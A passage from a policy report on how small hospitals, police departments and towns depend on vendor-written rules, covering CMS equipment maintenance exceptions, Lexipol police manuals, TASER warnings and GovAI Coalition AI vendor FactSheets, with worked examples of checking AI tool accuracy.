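If a hospital wants to inspect a model of infusion pump every two years instead of every year, CMS's *Revised State Operations Manual (SOM) Hospital Appendix A* (2014) requires a qualified person, normally a clinical or biomedical engineer or technician, to make the decision. That person considers how badly a faulty pump could hurt someone, how many patients it could affect, whether spare pumps are available and how often this or a very similar model has failed. The decision can also depend on where a device is used, since a slightly inaccurate scale may not matter much in an adult clinic but could be dangerous in a neonatal intensive care unit.

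A hospital that changes a maker's maintenance schedule writes down the new schedule, the reasons for it and how it differs from the maker's. The hospital must follow the new schedule strictly, record failures, investigate whether the schedule caused them and use the results to correct the programme. California similarly holds AI developers to their own safety frameworks, but a hospital inspector can also ask for the evidence behind the hospital's choice.

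The exclusions are harder to justify than the procedure. CMS applies the imaging exclusion even to ultrasound and MRI machines, which don't emit ionising radiation. Wang (2014) points out that the regulation CMS cites for imaging requires only periodic inspection and prompt correction of hazards, and blames the exclusion on lobbying by manufacturers through clinical associations. Wang worked for a company that services hospital equipment, so he had a commercial interest too. But Bonner (2014) also thought the industry's outcry had probably led to the exclusion. The groups that objected included the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, which lobbies for manufacturers.

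The engineers influenced the text as well. Paul Kelley, who co-chaired AAMI's committee on equipment management, told Lower (2014) that CMS "took verbiage right out of our standard". A committee standard at least has to get past objections from several interests, but its users were again the people the rule governed. The two guides CMS offered as examples of accepted practice also weren't free. Health Facilities Management's *Maintenance alternatives* lists the AAMI standard at $120 and an ASHE book at $125.

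### When the hospital can't get the manual

A hospital normally has to explain how its maintenance programme differs from the maker's recommendations. CMS waives this requirement if the hospital can't obtain the recommendations because the equipment is old or the maker restricts access to them. The hospital must still be able to tell an inspector how it knows its maintenance is appropriate.

The waiver helps with a ten-year-old ventilator that the staff know well, but not with a new kind of machine, which the hospital must maintain according to recommendations it may not have access to. Wang argues that this forces hospitals to buy the maker's service contract until enough maintenance history exists, and that the maker may not share the history its technicians collect. Engineers told Lower that a technician's report often contains little more than the hours worked and confirmation that the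 machine functions. Without the manual, the hospital also can't compare its own results with those of the maker's method.

Karen Waninger, who ran clinical engineering at a hospital network in Indianapolis, told Lower that the network spent $750,000 a year on service contracts for one specialised surgical device at three hospitals. A maker can refuse to supply the manual and still earn money from customers who have to follow it. For lasers, by contrast, the FDA requires makers to supply maintenance instructions to buyers, and to anyone else at cost. Makers may have legitimate trade secrets to protect, which is a reason to limit what CMS makes binding.

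### Small hospitals

Critical access hospitals are small, mostly rural hospitals with no more than 25 inpatient beds. CMS issued parallel rules for them in August 2014, almost eight months after the rules for larger hospitals. CMS's *Critical Access Hospital (CAH) Equipment Maintenance Requirements* (2014) has the same exclusions and requires the same proof that qualified people make the decisions. It acknowledges that manufacturers' recommendations may not be available to these hospitals or their contractors.

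The same rules take a small hospital more staff time per machine, because CMS lets a hospital write one assessment for all its identical machines. If assessing a model of pump takes 20 hours and the new schedule saves half an hour per pump each year, a hospital with 400 pumps saves 200 hours a year and makes up the assessment time in about five weeks. A hospital with 20 pumps saves 10 hours a year and needs two years, not counting the time it spends reviewing the programme.

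Stymiest, in *A Brief AEM Overview*, writes that some hospitals hesitate to start an alternative equipment maintenance programme "simply because of the paperwork involved". This is a consultant's impression, not a survey finding, and it isn't limited to small hospitals. A hospital working alone might also need years to collect enough data, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Creating a winning alternative equipment maintenance (AEM) strategy*. It can use records pooled by a maintenance company, but Arnett (2025) reports that it needs access to the underlying records, not just a summary. A small hospital may therefore end up depending on a contractor instead of the maker.

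The 2013 memo did help one hospital, the 25-bed Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon. When it came out, the technician Michael Shepherd was arranging to buy a $5,000 flow meter because a ventilator's maker specified it for maintenance, although staff had used the brand before and disliked it. The memo allowed any tool that gave equivalent results, so Shepherd dropped the purchase. He still worried about vague terms such as "sufficient" history, and told Lower that "nobody likes that insecurity".

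Grande Ronde had certified technicians who had been setting maintenance schedules before 2011. Its experience suggests that a hospital's ability to use a right to deviate depends less on its size than on whether it has someone qualified to do so. A hospital without such a person can still comply by following the maker's schedule, but it pays for maintenance that others have found unnecessary. Matthew Baretich, a consultant who helped to lead the campaign against the 2011 memo, told Arnett that inspectors now ask hospitals that follow manufacturers' schedules entirely why they aren't using AEM. He had heard estimates that a good AEM programme cuts the labour of routine maintenance by 10 per cent or more.

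### A maintenance history for AI

A public body could claim a similar right to depart from an AI vendor's instructions if it kept comparable records. CMS looks at the number, frequency and nature of past failures, and for evidence that the alternative method doesn't make the equipment perform worse. For an AI tool, that would mean a dated log of what staff used it for, how often, which model version and settings they used, what errors they found and whether anyone was harmed.

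The log would have to include failures caused by user error, which CMS doesn't require in hospitals' maintenance records. Hospitals track those failures separately if they harm or nearly harm a patient. With a chatbot, mistakes often result from both a clerk's vague request and the model's wrong guess, so leaving out "user errors" would make the tool look safer than it is in that office.

Suppose a vendor's instructions require staff to check every appointment letter that its tool drafts, and a small hospital wants to check only one in five. If staff check 1,000 letters and find no serious errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 3 in 1,000, provided those letters are typical. A hospital that sends 50 letters a week would need 20 weeks to do this. If the vendor replaces the model every 12 weeks, the count has to restart after 600 letters,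 which is only enough to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 5 in 1,000. A hospital that sends 1,000 letters a week would finish in one week.

Whether the count must start again depends on how much the model has changed. CMS requires hospitals to retest equipment after major upgrades, and a pump's maker can usually describe what an upgrade altered. An AI vendor may not know every effect of an update. For example, the new version could get more dates right but start to mistranslate instructions for Spanish-speaking patients. AAMI's 2024 standard on AEM treats equipment as "new" only when the technology is new to the industry, so hospitals can use records of similar models for a unit they have just bought. It is harder to decide whether two versions of an AI model are similar enough to rely on the earlier version's records.

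The old log would still be useful, because staff could test the new version on the letters that the previous one got wrong. Small hospitals could also pool their logs, as they already do with pump records, if they used the same version for the same task with similar settings. They would need the vendor to identify the version and announce each change, which a standard contract may not require.

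## Police manuals and weapon warnings written by companies

Police departments that have nobody to write their rules can buy ready-made manuals from Lexipol, a company that started in California in 2003. The manuals contain policies on subjects ranging from shootings and racial profiling to sick leave. Once a police chief adopts a manual, officers have to follow it. Departments also use safety text from companies that sell them equipment, such as TASER International, now Axon, which writes warnings and training materials for the electric stun weapons it makes.

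Neither case involves AI. TASER's warnings are closer to an AI developer's guidance, because the company writes them about its own product. Lexipol's product is the policy itself, so its manuals are more like the template that states copied from TeachAI, except that Lexipol charges for them and claims copyright in what departments adapt from them.

### Lexipol's customers

In *Lexipol*, Eagly and Schwartz (2018) asked California's 200 largest police and sheriff's departments for their manuals and records of their dealings with the company Lexipol. They received thousands of pages, including contracts and emails, and also interviewed Lexipol executives. Of the 200 departments, 174 had access to Lexipol's service, and 166 of those had adopted a manual carrying its copyright. The other eight used the service for reference and kept their own manuals.

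Lexipol says that 95 per cent of California's law enforcement agencies subscribe. That is plausible, because small departments are the most likely to subscribe. In the study, 95 per cent of departments with fewer than 100 officers did, compared with two of the ten with at least 1,000. Nationally, the company grew from about 40 agencies in 2003 to more than 3,000 in 35 states by 2017, including about 500 fire departments and other public safety bodies.

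The price helps explain the growth. Lexipol charged the sheriff's office in rural Calaveras County, which had between 50 and 60 officers, $8,600 for the first year. In a sales document for another department, the company estimated that keeping a manual up to date takes 50 to 80 per cent of one officer's time, and that an officer can cost more than $100,000 a year. On those figures, a department would spend at least $50,000 a year doing the work itself. Even if that estimate is far too high, the subscription would still be cheaper. Some departments pay nothing because their city's insurer covers the cost.

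### Policy as protection from lawsuits

The business of writing police manuals grew out of liability law. A 1959 California law shielded police agencies from some damages claims over car chases if they had a written pursuit policy. Bruce Praet, a former officer who defended police in court, wrote one for his clients. He later wrote whole manuals and co-founded Lexipol.

Eagly and Schwartz found that Lexipol still sells its manuals mainly as protection from lawsuits. The company made no claims about deaths or public trust in its marketing. According to one slide, Oregon agencies that had fully adopted Lexipol had 45 per cent fewer litigated claims than agencies that hadn't. The company gave the researchers no data to support such figures, and departments that replace a whole manual may be better run anyway.

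A policy that prevents wrongful shootings also prevents lawsuits, so the two aims often coincide, but they can conflict over a single word. When several police organisations published a model policy on the use of force, Praet advised departments not to change their own policies to match it, partly because it told officers what they "shall" do. If an officer breaks a "shall" rule, the injured person's lawyer can show the jury that the officer violated policy. Using "should" instead avoids that problem but leaves the officer freer to do what the rule was meant to prevent.

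There is a reasonable case for "should". A police chief whose article Lexipol republished argued that an officer acting reasonably will eventually violate any absolute ban. A ban on shooting at moving vehicles, for example, might make no exception for a driver who is running people over. But a department could write that exception into the rule and still use "shall" for everything else.

After the police murder of George Floyd in 2020, many reformers wanted policies that banned chokeholds and required officers to try to calm a situation before using force. *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform* (Eagly and Schwartz, 2022) reports that Lexipol declined to include these rules and kept its text close to the Supreme Court's minimum standard, under which force must be "objectively reasonable".

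Lexipol also opposed a California bill that would allow police to use force only when necessary, and its leaders claimed credit for wording that made the bill less restrictive. After the bill passed, Lexipol told subscribers that nothing had changed and that they could keep relying on the Supreme Court's standard. But the legislature and the state's police training commission thought the law did limit police powers. Departments that relied on Lexipol to explain the law were therefore getting advice from a company that had opposed it.

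Eagly and Schwartz support the reforms, and the research they cite finds that stricter policies correlate with less police violence. Police unions opposed many of the changes, so some departments would probably have rejected them even without Lexipol's advice. But Lexipol had about 3,500 subscribers by then, close to a fifth of American law enforcement agencies, and its decisions about the standard text reached every subscriber.

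### Who is the policymaker?

Lexipol told customers it would "never assume the position as any agency's 'policy-maker,'" and its standard contract says the company has no liability to subscribers. A person injured by an unconstitutional city policy can sue the city, so if a court finds fault with a policy that Lexipol wrote, the city pays. The company argued that it only suggests content and cannot insure what it doesn't control, and that accepting liability would raise its prices dramatically.

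The argument is weaker because departments cannot easily find out why Lexipol chose its wording. In 2015 a sergeant in Irvine, California, emailed the company to ask where its definitions of force and of an "imminent" threat came from. The company replied the same day that both came from "federal guidelines" but did not name any. Lexipol executives told Eagly and Schwartz that explanatory guides existed but admitted they were a "well-kept secret" because subscribers had trouble finding them online.

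Updates arrive every few weeks, and a department can accept, edit or reject each one. Legally this is safer than a rule that follows a vendor's text "as amended", but the software makes accepting the easiest option. Accepting an update to a section replaces the whole section, including any sentences the department has added, unless someone merges the two versions by hand. A busy lieutenant could unknowingly delete a rule that the city council had asked for.

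Copyright makes it harder for departments to learn from one another. Under the contracts in the study, Lexipol's copyright also covered anything a department wrote based on the company's text. When Lexipol learned that police in Tustin had shared parts of their manual without its copyright stamp, its chief executive asked the chief which other agencies might be using the text. The San Francisco sheriff ended a consulting arrangement over the issue.

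Departments may still publish their manuals. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, tracked 200 large cities from July 2019 and found that the number with manuals online rose from 99 to 122 in about a year, mostly because of a new California law. A quarter of the cities with manuals online had bought much or all of the text from Lexipol. Only 21 of the 122 met all the project's standards for access, which include dating every policy.

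### Lexipol's reply, and how often departments edit

Lexipol points out in *Our Commitment to Public Safety Policy Transparency* that 48 per cent of US police departments have ten or fewer officers. It encourages departments to review every policy and involve residents, and says each new policy now comes with a guide. It also says an agency owns its policy content even after it stops being a customer. That is hard to reconcile with the older contracts, so Lexipol may have changed its terms.

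Lexipol's critics accept part of this defence. Eagly and Schwartz, who didn't compare the quality of its policies with that of others, think subscribers may well have more complete and current manuals than they would have written themselves. They recommend using the company's text as a first draft. A California insurer that pays for its members' subscriptions gives the same advice, warning that using another body's policy "can be a trap for the unwary".

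The evidence on whether departments follow this advice is poor. According to Lexipol's data, about 60 per cent of customers change less than a fifth of the manual. The company had not checked how many of the changes were substantive and how many only replaced a name or job title. A department that rewrote only its policy on deadly force would be counted in that 60 per cent, even though it had changed the most important part of the manual.

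Larger cities can write police policies without a vendor. Austin's police department had a contract with Lexipol, and the city's Office of Police Oversight asked 15 other cities how they wrote their policies. None of the eight that replied, including Dallas, Denver and San Francisco, bought policies from a vendor. Baltimore had paid Lexipol $340,000 in 2013 but ended the contract early. The city never published any of the policies the company developed, and has since hired staff to write its own.

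The Austin office concluded that departments can keep up with the law without vendors. Its survey supports this conclusion for big cities, but not for a department with ten officers. The office also noted that even a city that avoids vendors may end up with a vendor's wording if it copies from a neighbouring department.

### TASER's warnings and the word "Guidance"

Lexipol's text also covers Tasers. After Thomas Schrock died in Ontario, California, a lawsuit alleged that police had followed a Lexipol policy when they shot him twice with a Taser. Praet testified that Lexipol had many people who knew about the weapons but "not one person who was the go-to person". Lexipol later left the case. TASER International, also a defendant, had specialist knowledge, but it had been careful to say that it didn't set police policy.

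TASER International's eight-page *TASER Handheld CEW Warnings, Instructions, and Information* (2013) replaced all earlier versions. The company told departments to distribute it immediately to everyone who used the weapon, and told users to follow "all current instructions, warnings, and TASER training materials". In a footnote, it said police agencies were "solely responsible for their own Guidance", which it defined to include policy, training, rules and custom. It added that it had "no authority" to set policy or require training, although on the same page it told officers not to use a Taser until a certified TASER instructor had trained them. In another footnote, it said these instructors were not its agents.

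Suppose an officer fires at a man's chest during a struggle and the man dies. The company had advised against aiming there "when possible". If the department's policy still allowed chest shots, the company can say that it warned the department, which failed to act. If the department had banned them, the officer broke the policy. If an instructor had taught the officer to aim at the chest, the company can say that the instructor wasn't speaking for it. In each case, the department or the officer has to account for more than the company does, even though the company knows the weapon best.

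The disclaimer is partly right, because a weapon maker shouldn't decide when police may use force. But advice on where to aim and how long to hold the trigger is both technical knowledge and police policy. OpenAI's services agreement divides responsibility in a similar way.

### The 2009 change of target

In 2009 TASER issued a training bulletin that moved the recommended target area away from the chest. It still described the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm as "extremely rare" and close to zero. By 2013 the company was warning that a shock near the heart could, in rare circumstances, lead to cardiac arrest.

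The bulletin led departments to revisit their policies and training, according to the Police Executive Research Forum's *Electronic Control Weapon Guidelines* (2011). In the forum's survey the following summer, departments most often recommended aiming the weapon's darts at the back and lower body. The survey doesn't show how many had recommended the chest before.

An earlier bulletin led DeKalb County, Georgia, to shelve the 125 Tasers it had bought in 2004. *Stun Gun Fallacy* (Schlosberg, 2005), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, describes how the police chief, once "a big supporter of Taser", made the decision after the company said repeated shocks could impair breathing. The county had the authority to stop using the weapons, but it had relied on the seller to learn of the danger.

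Most departments in Schlosberg's survey depended on the company at least as much. Of the 54 in northern and central California that supplied their Taser policies or training materials, only four had created any training materials of their own. The rest used the company's, so an error or omission in those materials would have reached nearly all of them.

Lawsuits give Taser's manufacturer a reason to add warnings. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that two Las Vegas officers, badly hurt by Taser shocks in 2003, were suing the company for failing to warn their department properly. About a dozen officers around the country had made similar claims. Each new warning makes later claims like these harder to win, and people suing a city can quote the warning in court. Reid, Eisler and colleagues (2017) reported on this shift of legal burden to cities for Reuters in *As Taser warns of more risks,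 cities bear a burden in court*.

Cities don't always lose, however. *Excessive force, civil liability, and the Taser in the nation's courts* examined all 53 reported court decisions on police use of Tasers up to January 2007. In most of them, courts dismissed the claims against officers and cities, often because the injured person couldn't show that an unconstitutional policy or custom existed. Although these decisions came before the 2009 bulletin, they suggest that when responsibility moves from the company to the city, an injured person may get no compensation from either.

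### Guidelines from outside the company

In 2005, the US Justice Department's community policing office and the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), whose members are police agencies, published their own Taser guidelines. To revise them, PERF held a conference in August 2010 for 150 police leaders, doctors, lawyers and researchers. TASER's president answered questions about the company's products, and an ACLU lawyer also spoke. A working group of 25 rewrote the guidelines the next day. The members PERF thanks by name were mostly police officers, with a few researchers and a trauma surgeon, and none came from TASER or the ACLU.

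The result was independent of the manufacturer but not of the police. It was also more specific than the company's warnings about when to use the weapon:

| Subject | TASER's warnings (2013) | PERF guidelines (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | When the law and agency policy allow | Only against people who are aggressive, or resisting in a way likely to injure someone |
| Length of shock | The shortest that is objectively reasonable | Five seconds, then reassess; avoid more than 15 seconds in total |
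| People in handcuffs | Avoid when practicable, because they may fall | Only to prevent serious bodily harm, after lesser measures fail |
| Chest | Avoid when possible | Not among the examples of areas to avoid |
| Training | By a certified TASER instructor | Don't rely solely on the manufacturer's course |

Surprisingly, PERF's guideline on sensitive areas doesn't mention the chest. It gives only the head, neck and genitals as examples, even though the introduction discusses the 2009 bulletin. A department that used only PERF's independent text could have missed one of the manufacturer's most important warnings. PERF did advise departments to read those warnings as well.

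PERF also covered what happens after the weapon is fired, which the company had less reason to do. It asked departments to send a supervisor to every scene, investigate any exposure longer than 15 seconds, compare officers' reports with the data each Taser records, and publish statistics.

PERF says that "many" departments adopted the 2005 guidelines but gives no number. Its 2010 survey offers some indirect evidence. Of 346 agencies, 194 responded, and nine in ten of those used Tasers. Only 7 per cent allowed officers to use them on people resisting passively, which the guidelines opposed. But most set no maximum number of shocks, and just under half had written guidance discouraging use on people with disabilities. For outside advice on their policies, agencies most often consulted the manufacturer and professional police organisations, and less often doctors and citizens' groups.

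Most respondents trained officers with both the manufacturer's material and their own. That suggests less dependence on the manufacturer than Schlosberg found in 2005, although the two surveys covered different departments. PERF surveyed mainly its own members, who were probably more likely than others to know and follow its advice.

### If the product drafts police reports

Both cases are relevant to how a police department might write rules for an AI tool. Suppose a company sells software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings, with a sample policy saying officers "should" check each draft against the recording. An officer who signs an unchecked draft breaks no firm rule. That may help the city in court, but not a man whom the draft wrongly describes as reaching for a weapon.

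The department could change "should" to "shall" and have a supervisor compare some of the reports with the recordings, much as PERF recommends for Taser data. If ten officers write 200 reports a month and the supervisor checks 20 of them for 20 minutes each, the checks take less than seven hours. The department would also need to make sure that the vendor's next policy update didn't change "shall" back to "should".

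## What AI vendors disclose to local governments

In 2023, staff at the city of San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, but the companies were reluctant to answer. Staff in other governments had the same problem. About 50 agencies met that November and started what became the GovAI Coalition, according to its *Government AI Coalition* page. The coalition is a group of public bodies, not the product of the same name that Deschutes County chose for its staff.

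The Coalition writes questions for companies that sell AI to governments, and the companies answer them. Those answers are about as close to the central case as TASER's warnings, because each company describes its own product, but here the buyers decide what the company has to describe.

### Members and templates

The Coalition had over 600 public bodies and more than 50 participating vendors, according to its 2025 board letter. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reported that it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies by April 2026. The public list on the GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* page ranges from New York City to a cemetery district in California. Only governments can sit on the board. Vendors can join most activities, but not those that may involve procurement. The Coalition says this rule protects vendors from being disqualified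 from later bids, and the rule presumably also limits their influence over the questions.

In April, San José's council approved turning the Coalition into an independent non-profit. The city's chief information officer told Andrews that this would make philanthropic funding possible. Members will then need to know who the donors are, just as school boards need to know who funds TeachAI.

The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes free templates for an AI policy for a council to adopt, a plan for responding to incidents such as a system leaking confidential data, an agreement to attach to vendors' contracts, and a FactSheet for vendors to complete. The policy template requires vendors to complete the FactSheet and comply with the agreement.

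The guide offers "fill-in-the-blank" templates for "even the smallest towns", but it assigns tasks to a chief AI officer, a procurement officer, lawyers, and privacy and cybersecurity staff. In slides from August 2025, the GovAI Coalition (2025) told newcomers that one person can fill several of these roles, and that the person in an agency's "AI Expert" role doesn't need to be an expert yet.

### Twenty-three questions

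The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* covers most of what a careful buyer would want to know. It has 23 open questions, which vendors answer in their own words. They have to describe the data they trained and tested the system on, the conditions under which it performs poorly, and the results of any study of its accuracy or bias. Under "Performance Metrics", the Coalition asks, "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" It also asks whether customers can keep using the current model when the vendor releases a new one, which few standard contracts make clear.

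Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, which uses nearly the same questions, credits a project by IBM's research arm as the main inspiration. A large AI vendor therefore influenced the form too, although its questions don't obviously favour IBM or anyone else. Sacramento includes sample answers from a fictitious company, which says in one of them that a customer who doesn't want the updated model "cannot continue to use the system".

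Vendors can submit FactSheets to a registry that agencies search when they want to buy something. In March 2024 the Coalition hoped to have 200 within a year, but in August 2025 the registry had a little over 50. Vendors may also give FactSheets directly to an agency, so the registry probably doesn't include all of them.

### What vendors wrote

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets, including some that are not public. Two of the researchers separately scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3, then settled disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, had published for judging how open public bodies and their vendors are about AI. The team also interviewed nine people who work for vendors and ten who work for public bodies.

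Vendors did best at explaining what their products are for, but only 16 of the 39 FactSheets earned the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle score and 7 the top. One vendor wrote that it had legally collected in-house and commercial datasets "with proprietary methods", but did not say what the datasets contained.

The answers on performance were worse. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no results, though 18 of these named or alluded to a measure. No vendor reported a test on publicly available data, which would have let a buyer compare two products or repeat the test. None earned the top score. One vendor came fairly close by reporting that its chatbot scored 79.5 per cent on the company's own measure of precision, against a target of 90. It was unusually candid about the shortfall but didn't explain how it had tested the chatbot.

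These scores measure documents, and a good product can have a poor FactSheet. The rubric also wasn't designed for FactSheets, so the researchers had to decide which answers counted towards which score. But the vendors had all chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, and vendors that don't take part may well disclose less.

### What "90% response accuracy" leaves out

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't do much with this figure without knowing the test data, the measure and the full result. Suppose the product answers residents' questions about building permits. The table sets the vendor's words beside an invented answer that a town could use:

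| What the buyer needs | The vendor's answer | A usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | "internal testing" | 500 questions that residents of three cities sent to permit offices in 2025, 100 of them in Spanish |
| Measure | "response accuracy" | Two permit clerks marked each reply, and passed it only if it contained no false statement and gave the right fee and deadline |
| Result | "90%" | 380 of 400 replies in English passed, and 70 of 100 in Spanish |

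The usable answer also works out to 90 per cent overall, since 450 of the 500 replies passed. But a town with many Spanish-speaking residents would learn from it that the tool gets three in ten questions in Spanish wrong, and could offer the tool only in English until that improved.

The number of questions matters too. If the vendor's system answered nine of ten test questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 60 to 98 per cent. If it answered 900 of 1,000 correctly, the range narrows to roughly 88 to 92 per cent, though only for questions like the ones in the test.

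Some vendors answered the performance question with figures that don't measure accuracy. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That reduction may be useful to a department with a backlog, but a tool can save that much time and still put errors in the reports.

### Why the answers are vague

Publication is one reason vendors use the form to promote their products. The first edition of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned vendors that their answers might become public, and the registry works partly as a marketplace. Vendors told the researchers they saw the form as a chance to stand out, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some buyers encouraged this promotion. A finance specialist in a small city cared little about how the AI works and wanted to know, "how does it solve the problem?"

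Vendors also worried about disclosing secrets. One said "everything's FOIAed", meaning that a competitor can get a company's answers through a public records request. Small firms without lawyers worried most. Mendelson wanted everyone to be able to read the rules for free, and the FactSheets are free to read when the Coalition posts them, but here openness seems to have made the FactSheets less informative. An agency could ask for a confidential annex if its state's records law allows one, but residents would then be unable to read the evidence behind the purchase.

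A company may have good reason to hide its prompts or the way it adapted a model. Secrecy is a weaker reason for not reporting how many permit questions its product answered correctly, because that number gives away much less unless the product did poorly.

Many vendors build on another developer's model, such as GPT-4, and can't describe training data they have never seen. Kuehnert and colleagues accept that these vendors really can't provide this information, which probably partly explains why vendors disclose so little about training data. It is a weaker excuse for disclosing little about performance, because a company can test its own finished product without knowing what its supplier's model was trained on.

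The last cause lies with the buyers. In the interviews, both sides acknowledged that agencies may lack the staff to interpret a detailed answer, which gives a vendor little reason to write one. The Coalition mainly checks FactSheets for completeness rather than accuracy. Agencies therefore rely on outside certificates such as SOC 2, an audit of a company's security controls. These show that the company handles data with some care, but not whether its chatbot gives correct information, such as the right deadline.

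### A vague answer as an opening

In interviews with Kuehnert and colleagues, both vendors and officials valued the FactSheet as the start of a working relationship, and the researchers don't conclude that it has failed. A privacy specialist in a large city said one vendor gave an honest, imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship", and the two sides then worked from that answer.

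A weak answer can also help a buyer decide what to ask next. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official who reads that can ask who the reviewers are, how many outputs they see and how often they overrule the system. Without the form, the official might not have known that the vendor relied on human review.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. It comes from people who were already active in or close to the Coalition, and the researchers, who volunteered there themselves, didn't measure whether the conversations led to better disclosure or safer purchases. Conversations also take time, which a town clerk who buys software twice a year may not have.

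Purchasing law can also make it harder for agencies to get information from vendors. In a GovAI Coalition question-and-answer document, a participant from Portland relayed advice from the city's procurement staff that vetting AI vendors "can be illegal in Oregon" because of laws on transparency and fairness to bidders. An agency there would need to check when in the purchasing process it can ask one company follow-up questions.

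### When a buyer turns an answer into a rule

Suppose a town puts the vendor's accuracy figure into its staff policy: "Clerks may send the permit tool's replies without checking them, because it is 90 per cent accurate." If the tool writes 300 replies a month, about 30 will be wrong even if the figure holds for that town. The town doesn't know whether it does, because it has never seen the vendor's test, yet it has made the figure a safety rule. A resident who misses a deadline because of a wrong reply will blame the town.

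Other parts of a FactSheet are safer to use in rules. A vendor could lose sales by saying that its product works badly on poor-quality audio, so a buyer has more reason to believe it. A narrow statement of intended use is more credible for the same reason, and intended use is also what vendors described best. A town could reasonably forbid the uses a vendor warns against without relying on the vendor's praise for other uses.

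The town would still need to watch for changes, because vendors that join the registry pledge on the GovAI Coalition intake form to "complete and maintain" their FactSheets. The town's rule should therefore refer to a dated copy, so that the vendor can't change the rule by deleting the warning about audio. The town can then treat any later edit as a reason to ask what has changed in the product.

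### The vendor agreement

A FactSheet alone commits a vendor to very little. The GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement is intended to add commitments that a public body can enforce. According to slides by the group that drafted it, one purpose was to give agencies "more teeth on AI-specific issues". A procurement officer attaches the agreement to the purchase contract, where it binds the vendor to ten provisions on matters including performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and audits. The vendor must also supply a FactSheet and keep it up to date.

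A shared template could give small buyers some of the bargaining power they lack alone, because a vendor might accept a clause that hundreds of governments use. This works only if the governments ask for much the same thing, but the Coalition tells each agency in its guide to customise the text.

There is little evidence of how often governments use the Coalition's agreement. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* page lists it among model clauses for buying AI. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) cites the Coalition's other guides and contains both a FactSheet template and a contract addendum for AI systems, which may or may not derive from the agreement. Members have shared more than 100 contracts that other agencies can buy from, but that number doesn't show how many include the agreement or whether any government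 has held a vendor to it.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, has proposed that states require standard AI clauses and make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing a contract. That would produce more FactSheets but wouldn't necessarily improve them, since 21 of the 39 completed forms in the study contained no performance results.

A vague promise in an agreement, such as "high accuracy", is also hard to enforce. A town could instead require the permit tool to answer at least 85 of 100 questions correctly, before launch and after every model update, with the town's own clerks choosing the questions. A tool that is right 90 per cent of the time would fail this test only about one time in 25, while a tool that is right 75 per cent of the time would almost never pass. If the pass mark were 90, the better tool would fail about four times in ten by chance, so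 a sensible vendor would refuse the clause. Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands about accuracy can prolong a negotiation or make it fail. At three minutes a question, marking the test would take a clerk five hours.

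## Independent options for a small public body

Nearly 90 per cent of Pennsylvania's 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents, and a handful of employees may handle everything from purchasing to payroll. Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) surveyed 35 officials there in *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, mostly senior staff in places with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least once a month, and more than a quarter used free personal accounts. Half named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use, while 38 per cent named money. According to PublicSource, 81 per cent had no policy on generative AI.

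The officials chose to take part, so their answers can't be taken to represent the whole country. An older national survey suggests a similar shortage. American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* reported that in 2024, 11 per cent of local government IT executives said one person was responsible for coordinating AI.

School districts have written rules faster than they have hired people to apply them. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey of 607 school technology leaders, found that 79 per cent of districts had AI guidelines, up from 57 per cent a year earlier. But 58 per cent lacked enough staff to support the technology used in teaching, and only 56 per cent required vendors to supply information on product safety. CoSN, a professional association, emailed the survey to technology leaders, so it may have missed districts too small to have one.

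*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year before. Critical access hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of sepsis. After allowing for size, ownership and other differences, they were no less likely to use generative AI.

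*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024 about 71 per cent of hospitals using predictive models checked all or most of them for accuracy, and 57 per cent checked for bias. Rural and critical access hospitals check less often than wealthier ones, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. Possible reasons for not testing include cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Comparable figures for generative AI are harder to find.

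Skipping the local check can be a serious mistake. Epic, which sells patient record systems, offered hospitals a model for predicting sepsis. When outside researchers tested how well it separated patients with sepsis from others, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes this as far below the advertised performance.

### The options compared

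A small public body that doesn't want to rely on the vendor's word has several alternatives. The ratings here are rough judgements.

| Option | Independence from vendors | Cost | Skill needed | Fit with the product | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public frameworks and standards | Moderate, since industry helps to write them | Free, or the price of a standard | Moderate to high | Low | None until a law, rule or contract adopts them |
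| Published outside tests | Often high, but funders differ | Free | Low | High only if product, version and task match | None |
| Help from a state or professional body | Varies, since many have vendor sponsors | Free or low | Low | Moderate | Usually none |
| Joint purchasing | Moderate | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate | Strong, through the contract |
| Paid audit | Depends on who pays | High | Moderate | High | Only if the contract gives it some |
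| The town's own small test | High | Staff time | Moderate | High | Only through the contract or a town rule |
| Not deploying | Complete | Lost benefits | Low | Not applicable | Strong over the town's own staff |

Every option has drawbacks. The free ones tend to be too general, and the ones specific to the product take money or staff time.

### Frameworks and standards

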